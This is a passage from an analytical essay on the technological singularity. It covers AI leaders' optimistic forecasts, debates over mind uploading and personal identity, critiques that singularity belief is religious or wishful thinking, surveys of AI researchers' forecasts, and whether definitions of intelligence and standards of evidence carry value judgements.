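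The first step in Altman's plan is to solve the alignment problem, meaning to guarantee that AI systems act on what people really want in the long term. Mowshowitz, in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, objects that Altman is trying to persuade readers that everything will be fine when by default it won't be. This is a fair criticism of the essay's tone, since Altman lists this unsolved problem first but most of the essay is about what comes after it. Amodei is more explicit that his good outcome is conditional. He describes what happens "if everything goes right", and in January 2026 he published a sequel about the risks. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he worries that governments, companies and the public vastly underestimate what could go wrong, though he still expects humanity to get through.

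Growth also doesn't guarantee that its gains will be widely shared. If the economy grew tenfold while the share going to ordinary people fell from a half to a twentieth, they would be only as well off as before. Amodei is hopeful mainly because markets make new technology cheap, as they did with mobile phones, and because he expects voters in democracies to demand access to treatments that work. This is plausible for vaccines, which cost little to copy, but less convincing for income. People now get much of their bargaining power from doing work that others need, and Amodei expects AI eventually to do nearly all of it. He admits that nobody has yet described a good economic system for that situation.

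Amodei's most ambitious economic hope is for growth of 20% a year in poor countries, which he says would bring sub-Saharan Africa to China's present income per head within five to ten years. At that rate, his starting figure of $2,000 per head would grow to about $5,000 in five years and $12,400 in ten, compared with about $13,000 in China today. The goal would therefore take the full ten years even if Africa's population, which is growing fast, stayed the same size. Amodei calls this a dream scenario and not something to expect by default.

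### Would it still be you?

Chalmers (2014) writes in *Mind Uploading* that people might keep up with entirely non-biological machines by gradually replacing the brain with artificial parts, or by scanning it and loading the result into a computer. In either case, it is unclear whether the resulting system would be conscious and whether it would be the same person.

Chalmers imagines engineers replacing a person's neurons one at a time with chips that do the same job. The person behaves normally throughout. If consciousness disappeared along the way, it would either vanish all at once when a single neuron was replaced, or fade while the person sincerely insisted that nothing had changed. Chalmers thinks both are implausible, so he concludes that an upload with the same organisation as the brain would probably be conscious. Someone who thinks consciousness depends on living tissue can accept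 one of these odd results instead.

Personal identity is a harder problem. Suppose a machine scans someone's brain without damaging it and starts a copy. The original person is still there, so the copy seems to be somebody else. The copy would be no different if the scan had destroyed the brain, and it is hard to see how killing the original could turn the copy into that person. But suppose surgeons instead replace 1% of the brain with artificial parts each month. It seems odd to say that the patient dies in any particular month, and if the patient survives each one, after 100 months the same person has an entirely artificial brain.

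Opponents can object to this second argument that a long series of individually harmless steps may still do harm, just as removing one grain never seems to turn a heap of sand into something else, but removing all of them does. They can also point out that if the surgeons replaced the whole brain in a second, the result would hardly differ from destroying it and switching on a copy. Defenders of gradual replacement then have to explain why going slowly matters. Chalmers considers gradual replacement the safest route, and says he would take it if the alternative were to remain in an ever slower biological body.

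Kurzweil answers that a person is a pattern. The particles in our bodies change within weeks, he argues, but the pattern persists, so it could also persist in a computer. He compares this to moving files from an old computer to a new one. But anyone can copy a file to two computers. Two copies of a person would continue the same pattern but live separate lives, and they could not both be the one person who hoped to survive. Kurzweil asks in the 2001 essay whether the person based on his "mind file" would really be him, and leaves the question open.

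*The Personal Identity Dilemma for Transhumanism* makes a more general objection. On the intuitive view, being the same person is a further fact beyond any physical or psychological pattern. On the revisionary view, which the philosopher Derek Parfit defended, there is no such further fact. Transhumanists need the revisionary view to argue that a person could survive uploading. But people usually want to upload so that they will be there to enjoy the future, and Parfit argued that survival matters in that way only if the intuitive view is true. Transhumanists who accept the revisionary view therefore lose much of their reason for wanting to upload.

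A transhumanist could reply that it is enough for someone very like me to carry on my projects. This hope is coherent, but it is closer to having children than to living for ever. The dilemma does not affect medical life extension, because a 150-year-old with a repaired body would be the same person in the ordinary sense. By setting uploading aside, Amodei therefore also avoids the most doubtful of the added premises.

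### Would it be a better life?

Almost everyone agrees that curing cancer or depression would be good. Amodei builds on such cases, and thinks that widely shared ideas of fairness and autonomy lead most of the way to the future he describes. People are less likely to agree as the changes move from removing suffering to replacing human abilities. Kurzweil supports the larger changes partly by defining the drive to go beyond our limits as what is unmistakably human. Under that definition, merging with a machine fulfils human nature, and a person who is content with an ordinary life and death looks like the exception. But people are also distinctive in how they raise children, bury their dead and make jokes, and a definition based on those traits could lead to a different conclusion.

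Altman suggests that a subsistence farmer from a thousand years ago would think many of us have fake jobs and play games to entertain ourselves. He hopes that future jobs will look just as fake to us and feel very important to the people who do them. The farmer would have been too pessimistic about us, so our own doubts about the future may also be wrong. Similarly, Amodei says it doesn't bother him that other people are far better than he is at video games or cycling up mountains. He thinks most meaning comes from relationships, which superintelligence would not take away.

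These replies work better for people who remain much as they are than for the people in Kurzweil's future, because he expects engineers to redesign some emotional responses to suit new bodies. The enhanced people might well say that they were happier. Such reports would be good evidence that a cure for depression had worked. But if the enhancement had also changed what people could regret, their approval would be much weaker evidence about whether we should want to become like them.

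## Do people believe in the singularity because they hope for it?

Someone who expects machines to abolish death has an obvious reason to want the forecast to come true, and critics have long suspected that people believe it because they want it to be true. They mockingly call the singularity the "rapture of the nerds", after the belief of some Christians that God will one day lift the faithful into heaven. Scholars have made the charge more carefully, some meaning that the forecast borrows a story from religion and others that people believe it without evidence. Only the second charge would count directly against the forecast.

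### An apocalypse with computers in it

Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, studied popular science books on robotics and AI, mainly those of Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec. In *Apocalyptic AI*, Geraci (2008) found that these books share three features with early Jewish and Christian apocalyptic writing. The ancient writers felt alienated in the present world, longed for a heavenly new one, and expected people to receive purified bodies so that they could live in it. In the modern books, people feel alienated by the limits of biological life and will copy their minds into machines, which will spread through the cosmos and live forever in a world of pure intelligence.

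Geraci took the pattern from texts that he and Robinson name as 2 Baruch, 4 Ezra, 1 Corinthians and Revelation. The first two are Jewish works from the decades after Roman soldiers destroyed the Temple in Jerusalem in 70 CE. Their message to a defeated people was that the present order would not last.

The philosopher Diane Proudfoot draws many more parallels in her chapter of *Singularity Hypotheses* (Eden, Moor and colleagues, 2012), a collection in which critics and defenders answer one another.

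| Theme | Religious writer | Writer on the singularity |
|---|---|---|
| Looking at it | Anselm: the light in which God dwells is too bright for the soul's eye | Kurzweil: like the sun, the singularity is hard to look at directly |
| A new body | Paul: a spiritual body replaces the physical one | Frank Tipler, a physicist: the spiritual body is a simulated one that cannot die |
| Raising the dead | Isaiah: corpses will arise | Moravec: superintelligent archaeologists will reconstruct past people |
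| Bliss | Maimonides: nobody on earth can comprehend the bliss of the world to come | Bostrom: human words cannot describe what posthumans will feel |

Some of these resemblances are deliberate. Tipler says that Paul was right about the spiritual body. Francis Heylighen, who replies to Proudfoot in the same book, thinks religion obviously inspired the technological version directly, and notes that Tipler is a devout Catholic. People who reject religion can also adopt its stories. Singler, an anthropologist, describes communities that aim to perfect human rationality and deride religion, yet return to religious tropes and narratives.

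Geraci, in *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, makes the stronger claim that belief in transcendent machines and mind uploading results from pervasive Jewish and Christian ideas about the apocalypse. If so, people from other traditions should find the idea less natural, and Geraci notes that other approaches are common in Japan. But in a 2016 survey of AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, respondents from Asia gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task within 30 years, while North Americans gave a 50% chance of this within 74 years. A Christian heritage may help explain why someone hopes to leave the body behind, but it doesn't seem to explain why people expect capable machines soon.

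The choice of books also limits the finding. A reader who picks popular works that promise immortality is bound to find that theme, whereas Good and Chalmers argue for an intelligence explosion without it. Geraci describes the vision of transcendence well, but the account is much less informative about the intelligence explosion.

### Where Proudfoot finds faith

Proudfoot calls the outlook of Kurzweil, Moravec, Tipler and Bostrom "techno-supernaturalism". She identifies its forerunner as the biologist Julian Huxley, who in the 1950s called for a new religion built on the findings of science. Kurzweil and the others say they rely on evidence where older religions relied on faith, but Proudfoot argues that they rely on faith too.

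She mainly criticizes Kurzweil's theory that a person is a pattern. Moravec's advice to keep many copies in different places makes the problem of duplicates worse. Upgrading is also a problem, because if a person simply is a pattern, changing the pattern replaces the person, and an upgrade is fatal. Tipler answers that the old and new patterns need only be close enough.

Suppose "sufficiently close" means at least 90% the same, and 5% of an uploaded person's pattern changes each year. The person survives each year, because 95% of the previous year's pattern is unchanged. But after three years only about 86% of the original pattern remains, so the person has not survived. These answers can't both be right, because if A is the same person as B, and B is the same person as C, then A must be the same person as C. Proudfoot considers treating "A is the same person as B" as partly true, as in fuzzy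 logic, but doubts that partly true survival would satisfy anyone who hoped to escape death.

Heylighen calls this nitpicking, because people also change almost completely between childhood and middle age, and we still count them as the same people because their bodies and personalities change continuously. He thinks gradually replacing the body could preserve this continuity, which seems a fair reply to the objection. But he thinks a machine reconstructing someone decades after death could not preserve it, so his reply does not defend resurrection.

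Proudfoot's direct evidence of faith is Kurzweil's response to such problems. He concedes that a copy of his mind would not be him, which contradicts the pattern theory, but then says that his "personal philosophy remains based on patternism". She compares this with Voltaire's definition of faith as believing what seems false to our understanding. The comparison is a little harsh, because it can be reasonable to keep a theory that has a known problem. Astronomers knew for decades that Mercury's orbit did not quite fit Newton's theory of gravity, but they were right to keep the theory until they had something better, because it had made a great many successful predictions. The pattern theory of survival has no such record, since nobody has ever uploaded a person.

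Proudfoot's criticism is strongest against the claim that future machines will bring back everyone who ever lived. The traces people leave behind fit many different pasts, so even a superintelligence might not know whom to reconstruct. There is also no good reason to think it would want to. Tipler suggests that the machines will feel an obligation to their makers, but Proudfoot replies that they may feel no more obligation to us than we feel to millipedes.

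Proudfoot also suggests a motive for the belief, drawing on terror management theory in psychology. According to this theory, awareness of death would paralyse people without beliefs that promise some form of immortality. Belief in the singularity could serve that purpose for people who can no longer believe in heaven. She adds in a footnote that this motive would not make the singularity hypothesis false, any more than it makes religious claims false.

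### Is the forecast itself an article of faith?

In another chapter of the book, Selmer Bringsjord, Alexander Bringsjord and Paul Bello set immortality aside and address only one claim about the intelligence explosion, that machines vastly more intelligent than people will arrive within a century. They treat this claim as they would a miracle in the Christian creeds. Both events are important, unobserved and remote in time.

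They recognize three bases for believing in such an event. Rationalists have a logically valid argument whose premises are each at least probable. Empiricists have seen the event themselves, or can reason validly from what they have seen. Fideists believe with little or no evidence. They then test Chalmers's three-premise argument for superintelligence. The argument is valid, so it provides a rationalist basis for belief if each premise is at least probable.

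Bringsjord and his co-authors argue that people who believe in the singularity are fideists, meaning that they believe on faith rather than on rational grounds. They point out that nobody has ruled out that human minds do something no ordinary computer can do. In 2012, a sharp toddler could converse far better than any machine, and no computer could take a mathematical description of an arbitrary function and write the program for it. They concede that this lack of progress "isn't much of an argument". Their more principled objection is that believers never say what a superhuman machine could compute that a human mind could not. They don't count extra speed, because a fast processor may still be doing something trivial. They also say plainly that the forecast might be true.

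The evidence from 2012 is now badly out of date. AI systems converse on almost any subject and write most of the code at Anthropic, so someone who thinks today that human-level AI is probable has ordinary reasons for it. The lack of a definition is a better objection, though Vinge partly answers it in his reply. He describes a machine that passes a demanding Turing test and is then run much faster, which he calls "weak superhumanity". This definition is at least as specific as the Turing test.

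The test is also too easy to pass in one respect. If each of the three premises has a 60% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all three are true is only about 22%. Someone could therefore count as a rationalist under the test without good reason to believe the conclusion. Many forecasters also do not believe the conclusion in the sense the test requires. A person who gives an intelligence explosion a 30% chance is not asserting that it will happen, and so cannot be asserting it on faith.

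The charge of wishful thinking fits people who are certain the singularity will happen. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) distinguish "strong" believers, who think AI will inevitably transform society, from "weak" believers, who think it likely. Vinge was at first a strong believer. In 1983 he was more certain of the singularity than of the processes that would produce it, which he called "not important".

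Vinge's confidence without a mechanism need not be faith, though it sounds like it. A decade later he named four routes to superhuman intelligence. If each had an independent 40% chance of working, the chance that at least one would work was 87%, so he could reasonably have been much surer of the result than of any one route. But having four routes would hardly help if they all depended on the same unproven assumption. Confidence without a mechanism is reasonable only if the routes could fail separately, and Vinge did not show in 1983 that they could.

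### The charge of a eugenic ancestry

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres ask why building artificial general intelligence (AGI) became a dominant goal in AI. In *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a 2024 paper presented by Gebru's research institute, DAIR, they argue that the values behind this goal are rooted in the twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics tradition. "TESCREAL" is an acronym for seven overlapping outlooks, including transhumanism, singularitarianism and effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good.

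Transhumanism is historically linked to eugenics through Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" and was also president of the British Eugenics Society. Gebru and Torres argue that discriminatory attitudes from the eugenics tradition, such as racism and contempt for disabled people, remain widespread among those trying to build AGI. In Fisher and Severini's summary, the charge is that techno-optimism is based less on science than on a political ideology sympathetic to authoritarianism and a newer form of eugenics.

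This charge is about a goal more than a forecast, so where the goal came from is more relevant. Knowing why a group wants to build something helps people decide whether to support it. But people can inherit a goal and have better reasons for it than their predecessors did, and whether AI companies discriminate today depends on what they do now. The history of eugenics has no bearing on whether software can improve itself. Only the paper's separate complaint, that nobody has defined AGI well enough to test it, bears on the forecast.

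In *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, Brennan asks whether the label is informative. The seven outlooks it covers are held both by people racing to build AGI and by people, like Yudkowsky, who campaign to stop it, which is reason to doubt that the label explains much about either group.

### What an origin can show

Defenders usually reply that a belief's origin doesn't settle whether it is true. Robert Oppenheimer recalled that the first atomic explosion brought to mind a line of Hindu scripture about the destroyer of worlds. The bomb worked because the physics behind it was sound, and that physics had nothing to do with scripture.

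The reply is correct, but the origins of a belief still affect how much weight to give someone's word. Suppose an impartial expert has an 80% chance of saying the singularity is coming if it is, and a 20% chance if it isn't. Hearing the expert say so should move a listener from even odds to 80%. If a hopeful expert has a 95% chance of saying it when it's true and an 85% chance when it's false, the same statement should move the listener only to about 53%. The hopeful expert's word is almost no evidence for the forecast, but it isn't evidence against it. The hope hardly matters when the expert offers an argument that others can check, such as a measurement of returns to research.

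In the short essay *Engineering Prophecies*, Geraci doubts that biological life will give way to immortal robots, partly because prophetic books have a poor record of predicting apocalypses. That record is a reasonable starting point for judging a prediction supported only by its story, but it counts for less when there is a mechanism to examine. His stronger objection is that champions of the idea rarely address how large the leap is from better email software to godlike machines.

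A second reply is that many believers expect disaster. This is decisive against the simplest accusation of wishful thinking, because these believers don't hope for human extinction. It is weaker against Geraci, since apocalyptic books also describe fire and slaughter. But those books comforted their readers by assuring them that the righteous would be saved, and Yudkowsky gives his readers no such assurance.

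Defenders also say that critics attack a caricature. Yudkowsky's complaint about "apocalyptism" on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's blog is an example. Eden blames films, saying that critics often attack their plots and have even attributed those plots to authors who reject them. The objection is fair against people who dismiss the subject with a picture of the Terminator. It fails against Proudfoot, who quotes at length from Kurzweil, Moravec and Tipler, the last of whom holds views about as extreme as any caricature.

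### Just in time for the forecaster?

If hope shapes forecasts, it should affect the dates people predict. In the early 1990s Pattie Maes, a computer scientist at MIT, noticed that several of her colleagues expected to upload their minds into computers. She compared the dates they predicted for this with the years they would turn 70, and the two matched. The writer Kevin Kelly later named the pattern the Maes–Garreau law, after Maes and the journalist Joel Garreau, who had made a similar observation. According to the law, people predict that a technology they long for will arrive just early enough for them to benefit from it.

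Kurzweil is a clear example. He was born in 1948 and expects medicine to start outrunning ageing between 2029 and 2035, when he will turn 81 to 87. But a single example is easy to find, and Maes's sample was small and informal.

Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala tested the law in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012). They used 257 predictions about AI going back to 1950, of which 95 gave a usable date for human-level AI. They compared each forecaster's estimated remaining years of life with the number of years until the predicted date. If the law were true, most predicted dates should fall shortly before the forecaster's expected death. The dates did not cluster there, and the gap between predicted date and expected death varied widely, so Armstrong and Sotala found no evidence for the law.

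They did find that more than a third of the forecasts placed human-level AI about 15 to 25 years ahead, regardless of when they were made. Experts did this as much as amateurs, and recent forecasts looked much like old ones that had already failed. Predicting something twenty years away is convenient for a forecaster because the date is close enough to interest an audience, but few people will remember the forecast when it arrives.

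This second pattern may explain why the first looked plausible. A 45-year-old who can expect to live to 80 has 35 years left, so a forecast of 20 years falls within that lifetime whether or not hope influenced it. Comparing forecasters of different ages can distinguish the two patterns. Under the Maes–Garreau law, a 30-year-old should predict a wait of nearly 50 years and a 70-year-old a wait of nearly 10. If everyone says 20, age should make no difference. In their 2016 survey, Grace and colleagues found that researchers' seniority did not predict the dates they gave, which again counts against the law.

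Predicting the same wait year after year is suspicious, but it isn't always irrational. Someone who thinks human-level AI has a 3.4% chance of arriving in any given year will say every year that it has even odds of arriving within 20 years. But they should start to doubt the 3.4% as the decades pass, because at that rate the chance of seeing nothing for 60 years is only one in eight.

AI Impacts, the research group that Grace founded, later cleaned up and re-examined the collection, and also concluded that the Maes–Garreau law probably does not hold for human-level AI. But it found that people who volunteer a date in public give a median date about ten years earlier than people who answer a survey. Those who expect AI soon have more reason to write about it, and this selection bias will lead readers of books and interviews to expect AI too early, even if every author is sincere.

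### What AI researchers expect

Surveys reduce that problem by putting the same questions to people who did not volunteer a forecast. Three surveys included questions both about an intelligence explosion and about whether the results would be good.

| Survey | Respondents | Explosion | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, 2012–13 | 170 | Median chance of superintelligence: 10% within 2 years of human-level AI, 75% within 30 years | Average chance of 52% for good or extremely good, 31% for bad or extremely bad |
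| Grace and colleagues, 2016 | 352 | About half gave the argument for an explosion at least even odds | Median chance of 5% for extremely bad, such as extinction |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | 2,778 | Slightly more than half gave it at least even odds | 68% thought good outcomes more likely than bad; median for extremely bad again 5% |

Grace and colleagues surveyed people about the argument that once machines do nearly all research and development, technological progress could become more than ten times faster within five years. Fewer than a third of respondents called this likely in either year, so most of the remaining support came from people who thought the odds were about even.

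If people believed in superintelligence because they hoped for it, those surest of it should also be the most optimistic about its effects. Müller and Bostrom's survey allows a rough check. Participants in conferences on artificial general intelligence gave a median 90% chance of superintelligence within 30 years of human-level AI, against 50% for a group of the most cited AI researchers. The conference participants were more hopeful, giving an average 28% chance of an extremely good outcome against 20%, but they also gave a higher chance of an existential catastrophe, 24% against 8%. This pattern is what one would expect of people who think the technology will be powerful, but with 72 people in one group and 29 in the other, the evidence is suggestive at best.

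The 2023 survey shows the same mixture within individuals. Nearly half of those who thought good outcomes more likely than bad still gave at least a 5% chance of something as bad as human extinction. More than half of the pessimists gave at least a 5% chance of an extremely good outcome.

Surveys cannot show whether the hope or the belief came first. A researcher may expect superintelligence because it would be wonderful, or may have started to hope for it after becoming convinced that it was coming. People who believe in the power of AI are also more likely to become AI researchers, and most of those invited to respond did not reply. Answers vary for reasons unrelated to hope, too. When Grace and colleagues surveyed researchers in 2023, respondents gave even odds that machines would outdo people at every task by 2047, but the date was 2116 when the question was about machines being able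 to do every occupation. That 69-year difference in wording effects is far larger than any that has been traced to wishful thinking. The figures were also collected before AI systems did a noticeable share of AI research, so they are a poor guide to what researchers think now.

### Fear and money

Hope is only one motive that could distort a forecast. Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google in 2023 over his fears about AI, has said that the difference between optimists and pessimists is one of mood, and that he worries because he is "mildly depressed". Fisher and Severini quote the remark as a sign that the disagreement is not technical. They argue that much of it is about the history of technology, such as whether long trends can be expected to continue, and that knowing how neural networks work gives nobody special authority on that. However, Hinton's remark is about whether AI will turn out well,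 and people of different moods can still agree on what a measurement of AI progress shows.

Commercial interest is harder to set aside because it can push in several directions. A company that is raising money gains if investors believe its product will transform the world. The investor Marc Andreessen suspects that chief executives instead talk up the danger so that governments will pass rules that keep out smaller competitors. Andreessen invests in AI companies and would lose from such rules, so his claim may be self-interested too. Hope, fear and greed can each lie behind almost any position, so finding one of them rarely helps an outsider choose between positions. It helps more to notice when people act against their interests, as Hinton did when he gave up his job, or as OpenAI did when it published how often its models fail at its own research tasks.

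Sceptics have motives too. Michael Anissimov, replying to Bringsjord and his co-authors, suspects that many arguments against human-level AI are rationalisations of a feeling that humans are special. The philosopher Alva Noë, in NHPR's *The Ethics Of The 'Singularity'*, called the singularity a fantasy and wrote that engineers had not yet made anything as intelligent as an amoeba. Whatever his motives, that judgement has held up no better than the overconfident forecasts of people who expect a singularity.

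## Are there value judgements inside the forecast itself?

Even a forecaster with no hopes, fears or financial interest in AI has to decide what counts as intelligence, how much evidence to require and how far ahead to extend a trend. Critics have found value judgements or other personal beliefs in all three decisions. If nobody can remove these judgements and beliefs, the singularity is not a purely technical prediction, even when the forecast leaves out immortality and abundance.

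### Words that describe and approve

Calling someone courageous describes how they behave in danger and also praises them. Philosophers call a concept "thick" when it combines description and evaluation. "Good" and "right" are thin, because they praise a thing without describing it in much detail.

"Intelligent" seems to be a thick term, one that both describes and evaluates. Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024) argue in *Unsocial Intelligence* that anyone who defines or measures intelligence has to judge which kinds of behaviour are desirable, and that this also applies to definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI). "Improvement" is a simpler case. If a company trains a model that solves more problems than the last one but is harder to monitor, whether the new model is an improvement depends on how much we care about monitoring.

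In *Can the science of well-being be objective?*, the philosopher Anna Alexandrova calls scientific claims that contain such concepts "mixed claims". A mixed claim is an empirical hypothesis about a causal or statistical relation in which the definition of at least one variable presupposes a moral, prudential, political or aesthetic value judgement. One of her examples is that long commutes are associated with lower well-being. To test this, researchers first have to choose whether to measure pleasant feelings, satisfaction with life or good functioning, which is partly a choice about what makes a life go well. The choice also limits what they can find. If they measure only satisfaction with life, they can never find that someone who complains constantly is nonetheless doing well.

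"Once AI does AI research, machines will become more intelligent at an accelerating rate" is an empirical claim about cause and effect. It is also a mixed claim, meaning that it contains a value judgement, unless someone can define intelligence without making one.

### What exactly would explode?

The AI researcher Marcus Hutter thinks that he and Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, have found such a definition. In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Hutter (2012) treats intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Mathematically, an agent's intelligence is its expected performance, on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged over all possible environments, with simpler environments counting for more. Human preferences play no part in choosing the environments, and Hutter calls the measure objective and universal.

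*Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) gives this definition as an example of presenting a goal as purely technical when it involves social and ethical choices. According to *Unsocial Intelligence*, the choice here is to count only skill at reaching goals and ignore the ability to work out which goals are worth having. By this standard, a machine that devoted the whole world to making paperclips could be extremely intelligent. Someone who thinks good judgement about goals is part of intelligence would disagree.

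Choosing a definition of intelligence is a real choice, but it need not involve approving of what the definition measures. A locksmith can rate burglars by skill without wanting any of them to succeed. The philosopher Ernest Nagel distinguished appraising something by a standard one endorses from estimating how far it has the features that some standard lists. Under Hutter's definition, "this machine is more intelligent than that one" is an estimate. The critics have a stronger argument when they say that a definition influences what researchers try to build. If the field rewards only skill at reaching goals, it may produce machines that never question the goals they are given.

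Hutter's definition has an awkward consequence for the forecast. No agent can score above 1, so on this scale intelligence cannot go to infinity. He illustrates the problem with chess, where perfect play is the limit. Suppose a perfect program has intelligence 1, and after t years engineers have a program with intelligence t. Progress is steady and ends after one year. But if I is the program's intelligence and we use the score

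1/(1 − I)

instead, the same programs score 10 after 0.9 years, 100 after 0.99 years and 1,000 after 0.999 years, and the score goes to infinity at the end of the year. Hutter prefers the original scale for chess, because a program that gains 0.001 is only a tiny bit better. But he adds that among near-perfect agents a tiny advantage might decide which one survives, much as a split second decides a race.

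Chalmers argues that if the argument for an intelligence explosion works on one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on some rescaled measure, such as a logarithm. He therefore limits the argument to measures that fit our ordinary idea of intelligence reasonably well. If that ordinary idea is thick, meaning that it evaluates as well as describes, this limit may bring some evaluation back into the forecast.

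Hutter also asks who would notice an intelligence explosion. If engineers sped up a simulated society and its surroundings equally, the inhabitants would notice no change except that the outside world would seem to slow down. People outside would soon be unable to follow events and might eventually see only noise, because perfectly compressed information looks random. Hutter asks whether an explosion has really happened if neither group experiences one. Neither he nor Chalmers would count extra speed alone as an explosion. Outsiders could still see factories turning matter into computers, so a forecast about the physical effects could come true even if nobody agreed on what to call the cause.

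### Naming the tasks instead

A forecaster could avoid the word "intelligence" by predicting, for example, that by 2030 a single AI system will complete 80% of a published list of software tasks that each take an expert a month. Whether this is true doesn't depend on what anyone thinks of software. Somebody's interests determined which tasks are on the list, but that doesn't make the prediction value-laden, just as a couple's interest in the weather on their wedding day doesn't make the chance of rain a value judgement. Alexandrova likewise distinguishes values that determine what researchers study from values in the content of their claims.

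Chalmers also gives a version of the argument that uses neither a single measure of intelligence nor the word "intelligence". In this version, a second ability, H, rises along with the self-amplifying one, and he describes H as an ability "that we care about". So values determine which H is interesting, but not whether H rises. His examples of H include doing science, making weapons, taking over the world and bringing about world peace, and for each of them the link with the self-amplifying ability is a question of fact. The link can also be indirect, since a machine that is good at design could design happy machines without being happy itself.

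The same problem arises when someone treats a list of tasks as a test of general intelligence. *Unsocial Intelligence* collects several such proposals, which differ in what they count.

| Proposal | What a system has to do | What the proposal leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | Outperform people at most economically valuable work | Unpaid work, such as bringing up one's own children |
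| Employment test | Do the jobs that people ordinarily do | What people do outside their jobs |
| "Modern Turing test" | Turn $100,000 into $1 million over several months | Anything that makes no money |
| Coffee test | Go into an average American home and make coffee | Most abstract thought |
| Universal intelligence | Achieve goals in a wide range of environments | Judging which goals are worth having |

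A program that trades shares might pass the third test but be unable to find a kettle. Deciding whether it has general intelligence requires a judgement about which abilities matter. Two AI researchers, Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig, made such a judgement openly in 2023 when they wrote that language models had already achieved the "most important parts" of AGI. Models at the time were bad at arithmetic and at keeping to the facts, so the claim implied that these abilities were less important.

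Some researchers want a definition of AGI only as a common language. *Levels of AGI* proposes one to help people compare models, assess risks and measure progress. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues reply that the best scale for measuring progress may not be the best one for assessing risks, and that choosing a scale for risks requires a view about which risks are serious. They also note that the proposal excludes physical tasks without explaining why, although these are no harder to measure than mental ones. These are fair criticisms of the label "AGI", but they apply much less to a forecast that names its tasks and makes no claim about general intelligence.

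Alexandrova considers a related remedy for mixed claims, which she develops from Nagel's distinction. Scientists could turn each claim into a conditional, such as "if well-being means good functioning over a whole life, happiness can impede it". She replies that scientists would still have to choose which of the many possible definitions to study, and would face more value choices even in the details of measurement. She also thinks researchers who study divorce or orphanages learn something about what is good for people, and that scientists would waste this knowledge if they left every value question to others.

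Alexandrova's point about details applies to AI too. METR measures its time horizon at a 50% success rate. A system that succeeds half the time is very useful in mathematics when a computer can check each proof, but useless for prescribing drugs without supervision. The choice of 50% reflects a view, perhaps an unconscious one, about which uses matter. Alexandrova recommends that scientists expose such presuppositions, check whether they hold up across people's disagreements, and consult the people concerned. Much of this is easy for a time horizon. If the doubling time is shortening at both 50% and 80% success, the choice between them doesn't affect the claim that progress is accelerating. Forecasts of human-level AI do much worse on this kind of check, because the dates researchers gave in surveys shifted by decades depending on how the question was worded.

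### How much evidence is enough?

Even a forecast in neutral words might involve values when somebody decides whether to believe it. Rudner (1953) gave the classic argument for this in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*. Evidence never completely proves a scientific hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it has to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. We should be much surer that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk".

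Rudner thought the point was general. He wanted to know how confident the Manhattan Project scientists had been that the first atomic explosion would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and why they considered that high enough.

AI companies may face similar decisions. Suppose a company can spend $10 million on security before it automates its research, and its forecasters put the chance of an intelligence explosion within three years at 10%. If an explosion without the security would lead to $50 million of losses, the expected loss is $5 million, and the security is not worth the price. If thieves could use the stolen system to do $1 billion of damage, the expected loss is $100 million, and the security is a bargain. Assuming that the security works perfectly, spending C to prevent a loss of L makes sense when the probability is above

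C/L

which is 20% in the first case and 1% in the second. On Rudner's account, the company should reject the hypothesis of an explosion in the first case and accept it in the second, although the evidence is the same.

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey saw this as a reason to stop talking about acceptance. In a 1956 paper, he gave the example of a polio vaccine that may contain live virus. A doctor deciding whether to inoculate a child needs to be surer that the vaccine is safe than a vet deciding whether to inoculate a monkey, so a scientist who simply accepts or rejects the hypothesis that it is safe cannot serve them both. Jeffrey proposed that the scientist report the probability and let the doctor and the vet decide. In the security example, the forecasters would report 10% and leave the costs to the company.

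Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 10% has accepted another hypothesis, namely that the probability is 10%, and that accepting it also requires a value judgement. This does not seem to follow, because a person can be 10% confident of something without accepting a hypothesis about their own confidence. But Rudner is right that, in practice, forecasters have to decide when to stop checking and publish the number, and they should check for longer if an error would do more harm.

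In *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, Heather Douglas, one of the later philosophers who revived Rudner's argument, says that values may help to decide how much evidence is enough but must never take the place of evidence. Wanting a drug to be safe is no reason to think it is. She also looks at choices scientists make before they calculate any probability. In her best-known case, pathologists examined the same slides of liver tissue from rats exposed to dioxin and disagreed about which showed tumours. Counting doubtful slides as tumours risks needless regulation, while counting them as healthy risks harming people. AI evaluators face the same problem when an agent nearly finishes a task. Jeffrey's reply doesn't fully deal with this, because the way doubtful cases are counted has already affected the probability by the time anybody reports it. The best remedy is to publish the results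 under both ways of counting.

Katie Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agrees with critics that Rudner's argument fails as he stated it. But she defends his conclusion for scientists who advise policy makers, partly because of the form in which they must communicate their results. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, for instance, calls an outcome "likely" when its probability is at least 66%. A scientist whose estimate is "roughly two-thirds" has to choose whether to use the word, and may reasonably consider what readers will do with it. Forecasters who give odds on superintelligence can avoid this particular problem by publishing a range.

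### Who has the burden of proof?

Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis* and Chalmers's paper seem to set opposite standards of evidence. Thorstad writes that the hypothesis makes extraordinary claims about growth, which "should require correspondingly extraordinary evidence", and that low credence is appropriate until its defenders supply that evidence. Chalmers writes that even a small chance of a singularity would be reason enough to think about what forms it might take and how to improve the outcome.

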